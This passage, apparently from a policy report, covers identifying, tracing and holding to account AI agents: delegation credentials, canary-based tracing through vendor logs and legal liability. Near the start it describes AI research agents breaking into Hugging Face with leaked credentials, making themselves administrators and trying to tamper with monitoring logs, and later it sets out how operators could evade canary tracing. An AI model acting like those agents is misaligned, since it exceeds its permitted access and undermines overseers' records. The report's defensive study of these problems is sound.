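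OpenAI had to use the transcripts to identify individual agents. The transcripts showed that an unreleased research model drove most of the break-in, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played smaller parts. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied some rows from a private dataset. Hugging Face could not have made these distinctions from account names. Some agents tried to tamper with their records, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors rely on.

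Even a complete set of transcripts does not always identify a single responsible agent. The agent that discovered a credential was often not the one that used it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. Some of the agents that contributed to that result had finished their work days before.

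None of this mattered much for accountability, because every agent in the group belonged to OpenAI. It would matter a great deal if the agents in the group worked for different people, as with the software firm that serves four hundred shops through one account. It also matters to engineers who want to know which model to retrain.

### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI's technical report includes a plan to improve logging, monitoring and incident response. The company is introducing a common standard for recording logins, network traffic and administrative changes across its research systems. It is also installing sensors on individual machines and setting traps to expose intruders.

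The biggest change in monitoring is that software must now check the chain of thought in all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, OpenAI's next release at the time, the rule covers any work with tools. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had studied the same incident to improve the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the result does not show how well the system would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

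OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and the responders must pause the work unless they confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building tools to stop every run of a test at once, and to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

The new response procedure defines which warning signs staff must escalate, including agents coordinating across separate runs. It will also settle who can stop a run and who coordinates warnings to affected outsiders. The procedure addresses the failures of May and June fairly directly, since a message board like the one in Artifactory would now be a reason to escalate.

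These measures should help OpenAI notice sooner when its own agents misbehave, but they do less for a victim. The plan includes no commitment to give each agent its own credential, and no way for another company to check whether an intruder belongs to OpenAI. A company in Hugging Face's position would still have to wait for OpenAI to get in touch, or work out for itself that it should ask OpenAI.

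## Agent identifiers and delegation credentials

Investigators would have less to reconstruct if agents carried identification that others could check before dealing with them. Researchers and standards bodies have proposed several ways to do this, most of which extend the technology behind "log in with Google" buttons. These schemes mainly help with agents whose operators are willing to identify them. For agents without identifiers, investigators need other methods, such as searching a model vendor's logs.

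### What an identifier can prove

Chan and colleagues divide the task into identity binding, certification and agent IDs.

Identity binding means confirming who a person or company is, then linking them to an agent instance or its actions. It would show a third party that the agent is linked to a legal person. In the earlier example of the furniture shop's invoice agent, the defamed customer could have learned that a software firm ran the agent for the shop. The link would not prove that the firm or the shop was to blame. An agent may need several such links, for instance to a manager who reviews its work or an insurer that has agreed to cover it.

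Certification attaches signed claims to an agent, such as which tools it can use, how it treats confidential data or how much it may do without approval. The claims can come from the developer, the user or an outside auditor. A certificate for the invoice agent might have stated that a person reads its emails before they go out. The certificate would prove only that somebody vouches for the claim, so its value depends on how well they checked. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

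An agent ID is a unique identifier for one agent instance, and it can also hold the instance's certificates and the identities bound to it. It would link the same instance to two incidents, or a short-lived helper to the agent that started it. Existing identifiers do this badly, because a login token usually works at only one service and several users can share an internet address. With an agent ID, the employer could have told the invoice agent apart from the marketing tool that used the same mailbox. But the customer could not have learned where to complain from an ID with no identity attached.

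### One purchase, token by token

Suppose Priya asks her AI assistant to organise a birthday party for under £200. The assistant tells a specialist shopping agent to buy a cake for no more than £40, and the shopping agent orders one from an online bakery.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how Priya could authorise the assistant. The design builds on OAuth, which lets people give one online service access to their account at another without sharing a password, and on OpenID Connect, an extension that confirms who the person is. The assistant can then delegate to the shopping agent using an existing internet standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues).

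Each step produces a token, a small digital document with a signature that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. Combining the two designs gives four tokens:

| Token | Who signs it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| ID token | Identity provider | Priya's account, the provider's name, an expiry time |
| Agent-ID token | Identity provider | A unique identifier for the assistant, perhaps with its capabilities and limits |
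| Delegation token | Priya | References to the two tokens above, permission to buy party supplies for up to £200, an expiry date, an address for checking whether she has cancelled it |
| Purchase token | Authorisation server | Priya as the person represented, the shopping agent as the current actor, the assistant as an earlier actor, the bakery as the only place it works, permission to buy one cake for up to £40, an expiry time ten minutes away |

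Priya first logs in with an identity provider, such as Google, and registers the assistant there. The company that supplies the assistant could register it in the background. She then signs the delegation token, which includes a code computed from each of the first two tokens, so nobody can reuse the delegation token for a different person or agent.

South and colleagues advise against relying on the assistant to follow an instruction such as "don't spend too much". They suggest that a language model translate Priya's wishes into fixed rules, which she approves and ordinary software enforces. OAuth's usual permissions, which are labels such as "email" or "address", are too coarse for this. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards agency, points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that can express finer permissions.

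To bring in the shopping agent, the assistant contacts an authorisation server, a service that issues access tokens. It sends the server Priya's delegation token, a token identifying the shopping agent, and a request for permission to buy one cake for up to £40. If the server approves, it issues the purchase token, which the shopping agent presents to the bakery.

The bakery can check that a server it trusts signed the token, that the token is meant for the bakery and has not expired, and that the order is within the limit. It can also see that the shopping agent is acting for Priya. The assistant's name is only informational, and the standard forbids the bakery from considering earlier actors when it decides whether to accept the order.

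The bakery can't confirm from the purchase token that Priya had authorised at least £40, so it has to trust that the authorisation server compared the two limits. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft proposal, identifies this as a common weakness when agents from different organisations deal with each other. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) would require services to validate the whole delegation chain and each step to pass on no more authority than the one before.

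Jones and colleagues' standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token contains only Priya's identity. Whoever runs the authorisation server decides which sort of token to issue, so a shop can't assume that an order came from a human just because the token doesn't identify an agent.

Tokens can also be stolen. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026), a digital identity consultant compares many of today's tokens to cash, because anyone who holds one can use it. The remedy is to tie each token to a secret key that the agent must prove it has. If the leaked Hugging Face credentials had been tied to keys, OpenAI's agents could not have used them without also finding the keys.

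### Cancelling Priya's permission

Priya can cancel the delegation token, and any service that checks the address in it will then refuse it. Cancelling it does not automatically cancel the purchase token, because exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them. Engineers can build a system that passes cancellations along, but the standard does not require one.

Short expiry times are the simplest protection. If the server issued a ten-minute purchase token at 11:55 and Priya changed her mind at noon, the shopping agent could still order a cake until 12:05. The token in the standard's worked example lasts one minute. Expiry doesn't reverse a purchase that has already gone through, so Priya would then have to rely on the bakery's refund policy.

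### Where the standards stand

The basic parts of Priya's chain exist, but the rules for longer chains across several companies are unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, received several drafts on agents in 2026. Flanagan cautions that a proposal does not become a standard just because a working group discusses it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards to agents without new protocols. Its authors include engineers from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity company Okta. The approach seems reasonable for a single agent inside one company, but other drafts identify gaps in longer chains of delegation. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) points out that different types of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone.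 *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the whole chain.

Another IETF group works on workload identity, which gives each running piece of software its own credential in place of a shared password. At a June meeting, speakers argued that agents are simply another kind of workload, according to IETF (2026) minutes. This would have helped with OpenAI's shared Artifactory login, which identified only a group of agents. But SPIFFE, an established system of this type, confirms which machine or software container is running and not which AI model is inside it, as Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*

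The IETF has also considered how to connect the records that different companies keep. Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on the subject in May with *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, which describes logs and authorisation systems that each capture part of an agent's activity but cannot connect a user's intent to the delegations and actions that follow. In Priya's case, the bakery, the identity provider and the companies behind the two agents would each hold part of the record. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session took place at a later meeting, in San Francisco. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) proposes a common audit trail from the user's intent to the final action.

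At the same San Francisco meeting, the OAuth and workload groups discussed how identifying a piece of software differs from identifying one running instance of it (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*). The difference matters to anyone investigating a product that serves hundreds of customers at once.

In the United States, NIST has published principles for identifying and authorising AI agents, but not yet detailed guidance. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) opened the project in February with the questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 responses. NIST published ten principles in October, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to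 whoever launched it, with minimal, temporary permissions and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current technology does not fully meet all ten. It plans laboratory demonstrations and then a practice guide.

At a November webinar, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated existing public identity systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action. A way to confirm that a particular action is within an agent's authority was still "to be built", according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a group to work on this.

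Some researchers would avoid central identity providers. A decentralised identifier is an address that an agent's owner creates from a cryptographic key, and whoever has the matching secret key can prove control of it. Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registry suits people but not agents, because anyone can copy or retire an agent within seconds. However, a decentralised identifier doesn't reveal who holds the key, and an attacker can easily make thousands of them. To trace an agent to its owner, a victim would still need a credential from somebody who had checked the owner's identity, so decentralised identifiers reduce the central party's role but don't remove it.

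### How many agents identify themselves

Many agents don't use agent identifiers or delegation credentials. NIST reports that people commonly share their own logins with agents, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that operate websites through a browser and that the website cannot distinguish from the user. Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports that in November United Airlines said it would block unauthorised agents after some had made unintended purchases and changed customers' accounts. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible.

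The same article cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of IT and security professionals could not tell an AI's actions from a person's. This suggests that clear identification is uncommon, but the 68% is a share of respondents, not of agents. The figure also comes second-hand from an executive at Indicio, which sells identity credentials.

### A valid credential says little about motive

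Suppose the company behind the shopping agent has secretly told it to favour bakeries that pay a commission. The agent buys Priya a mediocre cake for £39. Every signature is valid and the price is within the limit, so the bakery accepts the order. The credentials prove that Priya authorised the purchase, but they don't show why the agent chose that bakery.

South and colleagues suggest adding a summary of the agent's goal to the delegation token, so that services can direct the agent to the right place. The summary would record the task Priya set, but it would not be evidence of what the shopping agent was pursuing. Ramil and colleagues would add a fingerprint of the model and measurements of its usual behaviour, to detect whether someone had secretly replaced it. This would not expose an agent that had favoured commissions from the start, because the agent would still match its fingerprint.

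An auditor could certify that it had tested the agent for hidden goals, but the certificate would be only as reliable as the test. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give useful assurances about whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

The best reply to this objection is that limits on permissions work regardless of motive. South and colleagues point out that an agent that is misaligned, or that an attacker has tricked, can still do only what its permissions allow. Priya can lose at most £40. This is a good answer for purchases, and it does not require anyone to understand the agent.

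It is less convincing where ordinary permissions are enough to do harm. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to blog, so a credential allowing it to publish posts would have covered the attack on Scott Shambaugh. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may get around its limits by exploiting a security flaw or picking up forgotten credentials, as OpenAI's agents did.

### Agents that outlive their owners' accounts

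OAuth's designers wanted a service to keep its access while the user was away. That is convenient for a calendar app, but it also allows cases like Sam's procurement agent, which ordered laptops three months after Sam left the company. With a signed delegation from Sam, investigators would have known who created the agent, but the delegation alone would not have stopped the order.

Expiry dates would have helped more. If the company had required a current employee to renew the agent's permission every 30 days, the agent would have lost its access about two months before it ordered anything. This rule works even if everyone has forgotten the agent exists, whereas a manager can only cancel the access of an agent they know about. The company would need to apply the rule to every credential the agent held, since a single permanent key would let the agent keep its access.

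NIST recommends that credentials last no longer than the work they are issued for. It also wants each agent to have its own identifier, bound to the user or system operating it, so that closing an employee's account could trigger a search for their agents.

If permissions expire quickly, an agent that prepares quarterly accounts might lose its permission before each run. And if employees receive too many renewal requests, they may approve them without reading, which NIST calls consent fatigue. A company could reduce both problems by making a team responsible for each long-running agent and naming a member who hands over the duty when they leave. It could also require frequent renewals only for agents that can spend money or change important data.

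The opposite failure occurs when a company shuts down an agent but leaves its credentials active for others to find. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes this risk alongside "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities grow while its permissions stay the same. Expiry dates partly address both risks, since old credentials stop working and renewal gives the owner a reason to review what the agent can now do.

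### Anonymity and privacy

If every agent had to reveal its user, people would lose much of the anonymity they have online. Chan and colleagues warn that this could endanger people whom others want to find, and could deter people from whistleblowing or expressing unpopular ideas.

Agents may also expose more about their users than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline learns very little of this when a person visits its website, but it might learn all of it from instructions passed along with the agent's credentials.

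The identity provider is also a privacy risk. South and colleagues acknowledge that a company such as Google could build a detailed record of what a user does by confirming the identity of the user's agent at each service. If the agent gives every service the same identifier, the services can also combine their own records.

Limited disclosure is the main technical reply. Priya could hold a verifiable credential, a signed document that lets her reveal only the necessary parts. She might use it to prove to the bakery that a verified person is responsible for the order without giving her name. The bakery could check the signature itself, so the issuer would not need to learn where she shops. If she used a different identifier at each shop, the shops could not easily match their records. Prasad and colleagues apply the same idea to chains of agents, with options to disclose the whole chain,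 part of it or only the current agent.

The bakery would still need payment and a delivery address, so Priya wouldn't be anonymous there. But Flanagan is right that a service can often confirm that an agent has authority without knowing who gave it. A library, for instance, could renew a book for an agent that shows proof of a valid membership.

To deal with cases where an agent causes harm, Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could check the owner's identity in advance and reveal it only when needed, for example for legal action. They compare this to how internet service providers can identify a customer in response to a criminal investigation. A victim would see only an identifier and would need a court order to learn who the owner was, as with the names GitHub might keep on file.

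Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to make such requests and on what grounds. Requiring a court order would put off many people with modest claims, because getting one takes time and money. The intermediary's list of names would also attract hackers, and governments might be tempted to use it for other purposes. Splitting the list among several intermediaries would limit the damage from one leak but would slow investigations.

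Limited disclosure also makes some investigations harder. If an agent shows a different identifier to each service, two victims may not realise that the same agent harmed them both. An intermediary could match the identifiers without revealing the owner's name to either victim, but someone would first have to report both incidents to it.

Requiring every agent to be identified seems a poor goal. Chan and colleagues accept that identity binding will not suit every use, and the case for it is much stronger when an agent moves money than when it reads a public web page. A bank could refuse agents without a verified owner while a newspaper's tip line continued to accept them.

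## Tracing an unidentified agent through the model vendor's logs

An agent that carries no identification still leaves records if it runs on a hosted model, because the vendor logs every model call against an account. Finding the right calls is hard because a large vendor may be serving millions of sessions (each a run of related calls) at once, and a report that some agent sent a nasty email at two o'clock gives the vendor almost nothing to search for. Chocron and colleagues propose planting something distinctive, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it, then asking the vendor which account's session contains it.

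### From an email to an account

Suppose the invoice agent from the earlier example writes from a free webmail address that reveals nothing about its owner. The customer's employer complains to the webmail company, whose abuse team has an arrangement with the main model vendors. The abuse team acts as the "authority", a role that Chocron and colleagues would also give to police forces and infrastructure companies. The trace then takes four steps:

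1. With the employer's permission, the abuse team answers the agent's email and mentions an invented case number, HX-7Q41-9903.
2. The agent responds at 14:06. The team sends the case number to each participating vendor, with a time window of a few minutes around the exchange.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. One vendor finds the number in a session under the software firm's account. It can warn the firm or suspend the account, or it can pass the result to the abuse team for investigation or legal process.

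Neither the abuse team nor the vendor could make this connection alone:

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Employer (victim) | The emails | The model calls and the account |
| Abuse team (authority) | The emails, the canary, the time the agent read it, any result the vendor returns | The rest of the vendor's logs |
| Vendor | The canary, the time window, the model calls and their accounts | What the agent does outside the model |
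| Software firm (operator) | The agent's instructions, tools and local records | The search request, which the vendor keeps confidential |

The trace ends at the software firm rather than the shop, but the log of the matching session also contains the model's input. That input normally includes the agent's instructions, so the log could show whether somebody told the agent to invent a fraud investigation.

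Such a search might have settled whether MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The agent read comments on GitHub, so GitHub could have planted a canary in one. A vendor that found the account could then have read its logs from the night of the attack, if it still had them. Because the operator switched between vendors, GitHub would have had to ask several.

If an agent doesn't answer messages but scrapes websites or breaks into servers, the authority has to guess where it will go next and leave canaries there. This is fairly easy when the agent harasses the same person every day or works through a company's staff list, and harder when it only favours a certain type of target. An alarm on each planted file or page records when the agent opens it, which gives the time window for searching the vendor's logs. If the authority guesses wrongly, the agent never reads the canary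 and the search finds nothing.

### Exact text and meaning

The case number is a lexical canary, which the vendor finds by searching for the exact text. A long random code almost never turns up by chance, so one is enough. In tests with operators who were not trying to hide, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation or a web server's response.

An authority may not need to plant anything. The vendor can search its logs for any long passage that the agent has read, provided no other session in the window contains it. For example, it could search for an email that the employer sent the agent last week, if the log still exists.

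Lexical canaries can fail even when no one is trying to evade them. A voice agent's speech recognition may mistranscribe a code, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before passing it to the model. Chocron and colleagues tested 30 canaries in the visible text of web pages. Each of the eight they report in detail reached the model more than 60% of the time, even after a language model had extracted the page's contents.

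A semantic canary survives rewording because it is a property of the content's meaning, style or structure. It could be a caller's mood or the way they frame a problem, or a web page's purpose or layout. To detect these properties, the vendor needs a trained classifier, either a small language model that reads the session's text or a simpler "probe" that reads the main model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). One such property can't identify an agent, because many sessions share it. Many callers are angry, for example.

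### Matching m of k properties

The authority therefore plants a combination of k properties, picked at random from a list of suitable ones, and tells only the vendor which ones it picked. A session matches if the vendor detects at least m of the k. Setting m below k allows a session to match even if a few properties don't reach the model.

A combination of properties can be rare even when each property is common. Suppose the authority plants k = 9 properties and a match requires at least m = 7 of them. Each property occurs in 10% of unrelated sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an unrelated session contains exactly seven is 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9², or about 2.9 in a million, where 36 is the number of ways to choose seven properties from nine. Including sessions with eight or nine raises this to 3.0 in a million. With 100,000 unrelated sessions in the window, the vendor should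 expect about 0.3 false matches, compared with about 10,000 if it searched for only one property.

This calculation depends heavily on the properties being independent, but real properties tend to occur together. An angry caller, for example, is also more likely to interrupt and to threaten a complaint. Suppose that in 1% of sessions each property has a 50% chance of appearing, and that in the rest the chance is slightly under 10%, so each property still occurs in 10% of sessions overall. Each session in that 1% has a 9% chance of containing at least seven properties. The 1,000 such sessions in the window would produce about 90 false matches, 300 times as many as before.

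Chocron and colleagues select properties with similar natural frequencies, estimated from 500 ordinary examples, and then measure false matches directly rather than assuming that the properties occur independently. One of their tests, on hacking agents, suggests that correlation between properties matters a great deal. On average, 6.3 of the 28 property detectors (about 22%) fired in an unmarked session. If they fired independently, a given set of seven would all fire in about 3 sessions per 100,000. The measured rate was 1.8%, roughly 600 times higher. But the unmarked sessions were repeated attempts at the same fifteen exercises, which probably made them more alike than a vendor's ordinary traffic.

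### Three tests of the method

For the chat test, Chocron and colleagues used a language model to generate 200,000 twelve-turn conversations about everyday requests for help. To plant each canary, they had the model rewrite one of the user's messages to include one of 30 writing patterns. They used about 180,000 unmarked conversations to measure false matches.

The web test used real pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, with 10,000 for planting canaries and about 200,000 left unmarked. The 28 properties included whether a page read like a news site or the site of a small local business.

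In the hacking test, an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen 3.5-9B tried to find hidden codes by exploiting flaws in fifteen websites built for the purpose. This test was much smaller, with 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches and 28 marked sessions in the version with five canaries.

The table gives a lenient and a strict rule for each test. The last column applies the measured false-match rate to a window of 100,000 unrelated sessions.

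| Test | Rule | Marked items found | Unmarked items matched | False matches per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Chat | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Hacking | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

The detection rates are impressive, but false matches are a serious problem at this scale. Even under the strict chat rule, the right session would be one of about 200 matches. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a ranked list for an abuse team to review, and a single semantic match is not proof. Narrowing the time window would help, since 1,000 sessions would produce about two false matches.

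The authority could also repeat the test with a new random choice of properties. If false matches in the two rounds were unrelated, fewer than one session in 100,000 would match both times. Requiring both matches would lower the chance of catching the right agent from 79% to about 62%. In practice, an account that matched by accident once would be more likely than others to match again, because its sessions tend to resemble each other.

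The detection rates for the web and hacking tests may also be too high. The marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detectors more text, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare examples of equal length.

A small follow-up, *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, supports the case for planting spare canaries. It used 200 synthetic chats and a keyword detector. After software reworded the messages, a rule requiring both of two canaries found 47.5% of marked chats, while a rule requiring two of three found 78.5%. Neither rule produced a false match in 200 unmarked chats, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-match rate of 0.5%, which would mean 500 false matches in a window of 100,000 chats.

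### Why avoiding the trace costs performance

A malicious operator can tamper with what the agent reads before it reaches the vendor. Lexical canaries are weak against this because they depend on exact wording. Chocron and colleagues try to make tampering hurt the agent's performance by choosing semantic canaries that the agent needs for its task. For example, a scam agent that cannot tell when a caller is frightened will be worse at manipulating the caller.

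The random choice makes evasion harder still, because the operator may know the full list but not which properties the authority picked. With a list of 30 properties and a rule of seven out of nine, an operator would have to remove 24 to be certain of escaping. Under the strict rules in the table, an operator who refused all content that might be marked would discard 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of ordinary web pages and 43% of ordinary hacking sessions.

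The experiments only partly support this. Under the lenient rules, tampering by an operator who didn't know the list reduced detection to 83% in chats and had little effect on web pages or in hacking sessions. An operator who knew the list reduced detection to 94% on web pages, 71% in hacking sessions and 19% in chats.

Tampering did do damage. In chats with nine canaries, it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages. The hacking agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another. However, these tests used more canaries than the lenient rules do, so they do not show how much damage an operator would have to accept to get chat detection down to 19%. A well-informed scammer might escape detection with fairly little damage.

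### What the authority takes on trust

The protocol depends on the vendor being honest. A vendor might prefer not to discover that a large customer is causing harm, and in the Hugging Face intrusion the vendor was running the agents itself. If a vendor reports no match, the authority can't check the answer. The authority could at least test vendors occasionally by opening its own account, planting a canary in a session and seeing whether the vendor finds it.

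The vendor must also have kept the relevant records. Chocron and colleagues assume that it stores each call's input, output, time, session and account for a limited period. If the vendor deletes its logs quickly, or has promised a customer not to keep any, it has nothing to search. Semantic searches may have an even shorter deadline, because a vendor that uses a probe needs the model's activations, and Chocron and colleagues expect it to keep these only in a short-lived cache.

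The authority also doesn't usually know which vendor to ask, so it has to send the canary to all of them, including companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI that host other developers' models. Each additional vendor adds unrelated sessions and therefore more false matches. If the right vendor doesn't take part, the search will fail, and any matches from the others will be false.

### Malicious operators still use hosted models

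Several reported espionage cases suggest that many serious attackers do not run their own models, so tracing through vendors could be useful against them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign itself and banned the accounts as it identified them over ten days.

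Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's agents automatically rebuilt its malware when security software recognised it. Another group, Chinese-speaking and probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that both state-sponsored and criminal groups continue to seek out commercial models.

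State-backed groups could presumably afford to run their own models, so their choice of hosted ones suggests that those were better or more convenient. But this evidence comes from vendors, who see only their own customers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that roughly two-thirds had used AI to build attack tools such as malware. A group that ran its own model would not appear in that dataset, so the figures can't show what share of attackers depend on vendors.

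The account identified in the logs may also belong to another victim. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using stolen API keys, the secret codes that let software use someone's account. Google's researchers found groups pooling accounts from several vendors behind shared relay services. In these cases, the logs might lead to an innocent company or an intermediary.

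Finding a stolen key is still useful because the owner can cancel it and cut the agent off, at least until the attacker finds another. But treating the owner as the attacker would be unfair, so the vendor should check for signs of theft before it suspends the account or gives anyone the owner's name.

### Agents with no vendor

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run an open-weight model on the operator's own machines, because no vendor receives the canary. For these agents, investigators would have to rely on ordinary traces such as network addresses and payments.

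Use of an open-weight model can still be traced when another company hosts it. Google found that malware used by APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, obtained its commands by querying a model through Hugging Face. Those queries passed through a third party that could have logged them.

Operators who avoid vendors give up less capability than they used to. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trails the best closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Running a model privately still takes money and engineering work, which will put off some operators, but those with the most to hide are likely to be among the ones who do it anyway.

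Some attackers avoid that cost by using other people's machines. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) describes a 293-day study by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys of thousands of open models that their owners had left reachable from the internet. Somebody had deliberately removed the safeguards from hundreds of them. The researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity.

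*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owner of a hijacked machine might have useful logs, but an authority would not know which of thousands of owners to ask.

### Searches aimed at people

The same search could identify a person, because people also paste text into chatbots. Suppose a ministry gives each official a slightly different version of a confidential memo. One official leaks their version to a journalist, who pastes it into an AI assistant to get a summary. If the ministry can get vendors to search their logs for the wording of each version, it will learn which user account the journalist used and which official leaked the memo. Since the vendor keeps search requests confidential, the journalist might never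 find out about the search.

Semantic searches could enable broader surveillance. The properties in the web test included religious and health-related content, and the list in the follow-up study included political framing. A vendor that built classifiers for such properties could also use them to find everyone who had discussed a religion or an illness during a given hour. Some users Anthropic banned had been building systems to identify and monitor dissidents, so there is demand for this kind of tool.

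As safeguards, Chocron and colleagues propose that vendors accept requests only from authenticated parties with a legitimate basis, limit how many requests each party can make, and record the requests for audit. The vendor would run the search internally, so the authority would not see unrelated conversations. Someone would review each match before acting on it.

These safeguards would prevent casual abuse, but they offer little protection where the government decides what counts as legitimate. Bystanders would also still lose some privacy, because the vendor has to scan every session in the window, and if 200 unrelated sessions match, its staff may read some of them. For that reason, a vendor should use lexical canaries whenever they are likely to work.

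Two more rules would be sensible. The first would require the authority to show that it placed the canary in the path of a suspected agent, which would rule out the search for the leaked memo. The second would require a court or another independent body to approve any disclosure of a name, though the vendor could still warn the account holder or suspend the account without that approval.

Unlike the identity schemes discussed earlier, this method does not require ordinary users to register their agents or identify themselves to every service. But it depends on vendors keeping records of what everyone's agents and chatbots read. The longer vendors keep these records, the further back an investigator can trace an agent, and the more a hostile government or a thief could learn about everyone else.

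## Who answers in law for what an agent does

Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after their grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Airline staff later told Moffatt that this was wrong, and Moffatt claimed the difference of 880 Canadian dollars, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. Business Law Today reports that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that the correct rules were elsewhere on its site.

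Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The member held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for all of it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*.

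The Air Canada case is fairly weak proof that a company cannot blame its AI, though people often cite it for that point. A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada barely explained its argument. The facts were also easy, because everyone knew whose chatbot it was, the airline could pay, and the tribunal found that it had been careless. A case against a company that had been careful would be harder.

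### Which claims require proof of fault

Whether care matters depends on the type of claim. The furniture shop's invoice agent sent a false email about a fraud investigation, and a customer lost a promotion because of it. Suppose the agent made the error because a clerk had misfiled a note. The table shows roughly how courts in England, Canada and most of the United States would treat the customer's possible claims.

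| Form of liability | What the customer must prove about the defendant | The invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional wrong | A person meant to do harm or knew the statement was false | Succeeds only if someone at the shop or the software firm wanted the lie |
| Negligence | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would | The firm never tested how its agent handles ambiguous notes |
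| Employer's liability | An employee did wrong in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful | The shop answers for its clerk's carelessness |
| Product liability | The product was defective, usually without proof of carelessness | The agent may be defective, but the law may not cover a lost promotion |
| Strict liability | The defendant did the act and it caused the harm | Under English libel law, the shop could be liable even if everyone was careful |

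The same email can be subject to different liability rules in different places. English courts have long held publishers liable for libels they did not intend, but the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of a bill on AI, lists defamation among the claims that depend on negligence.

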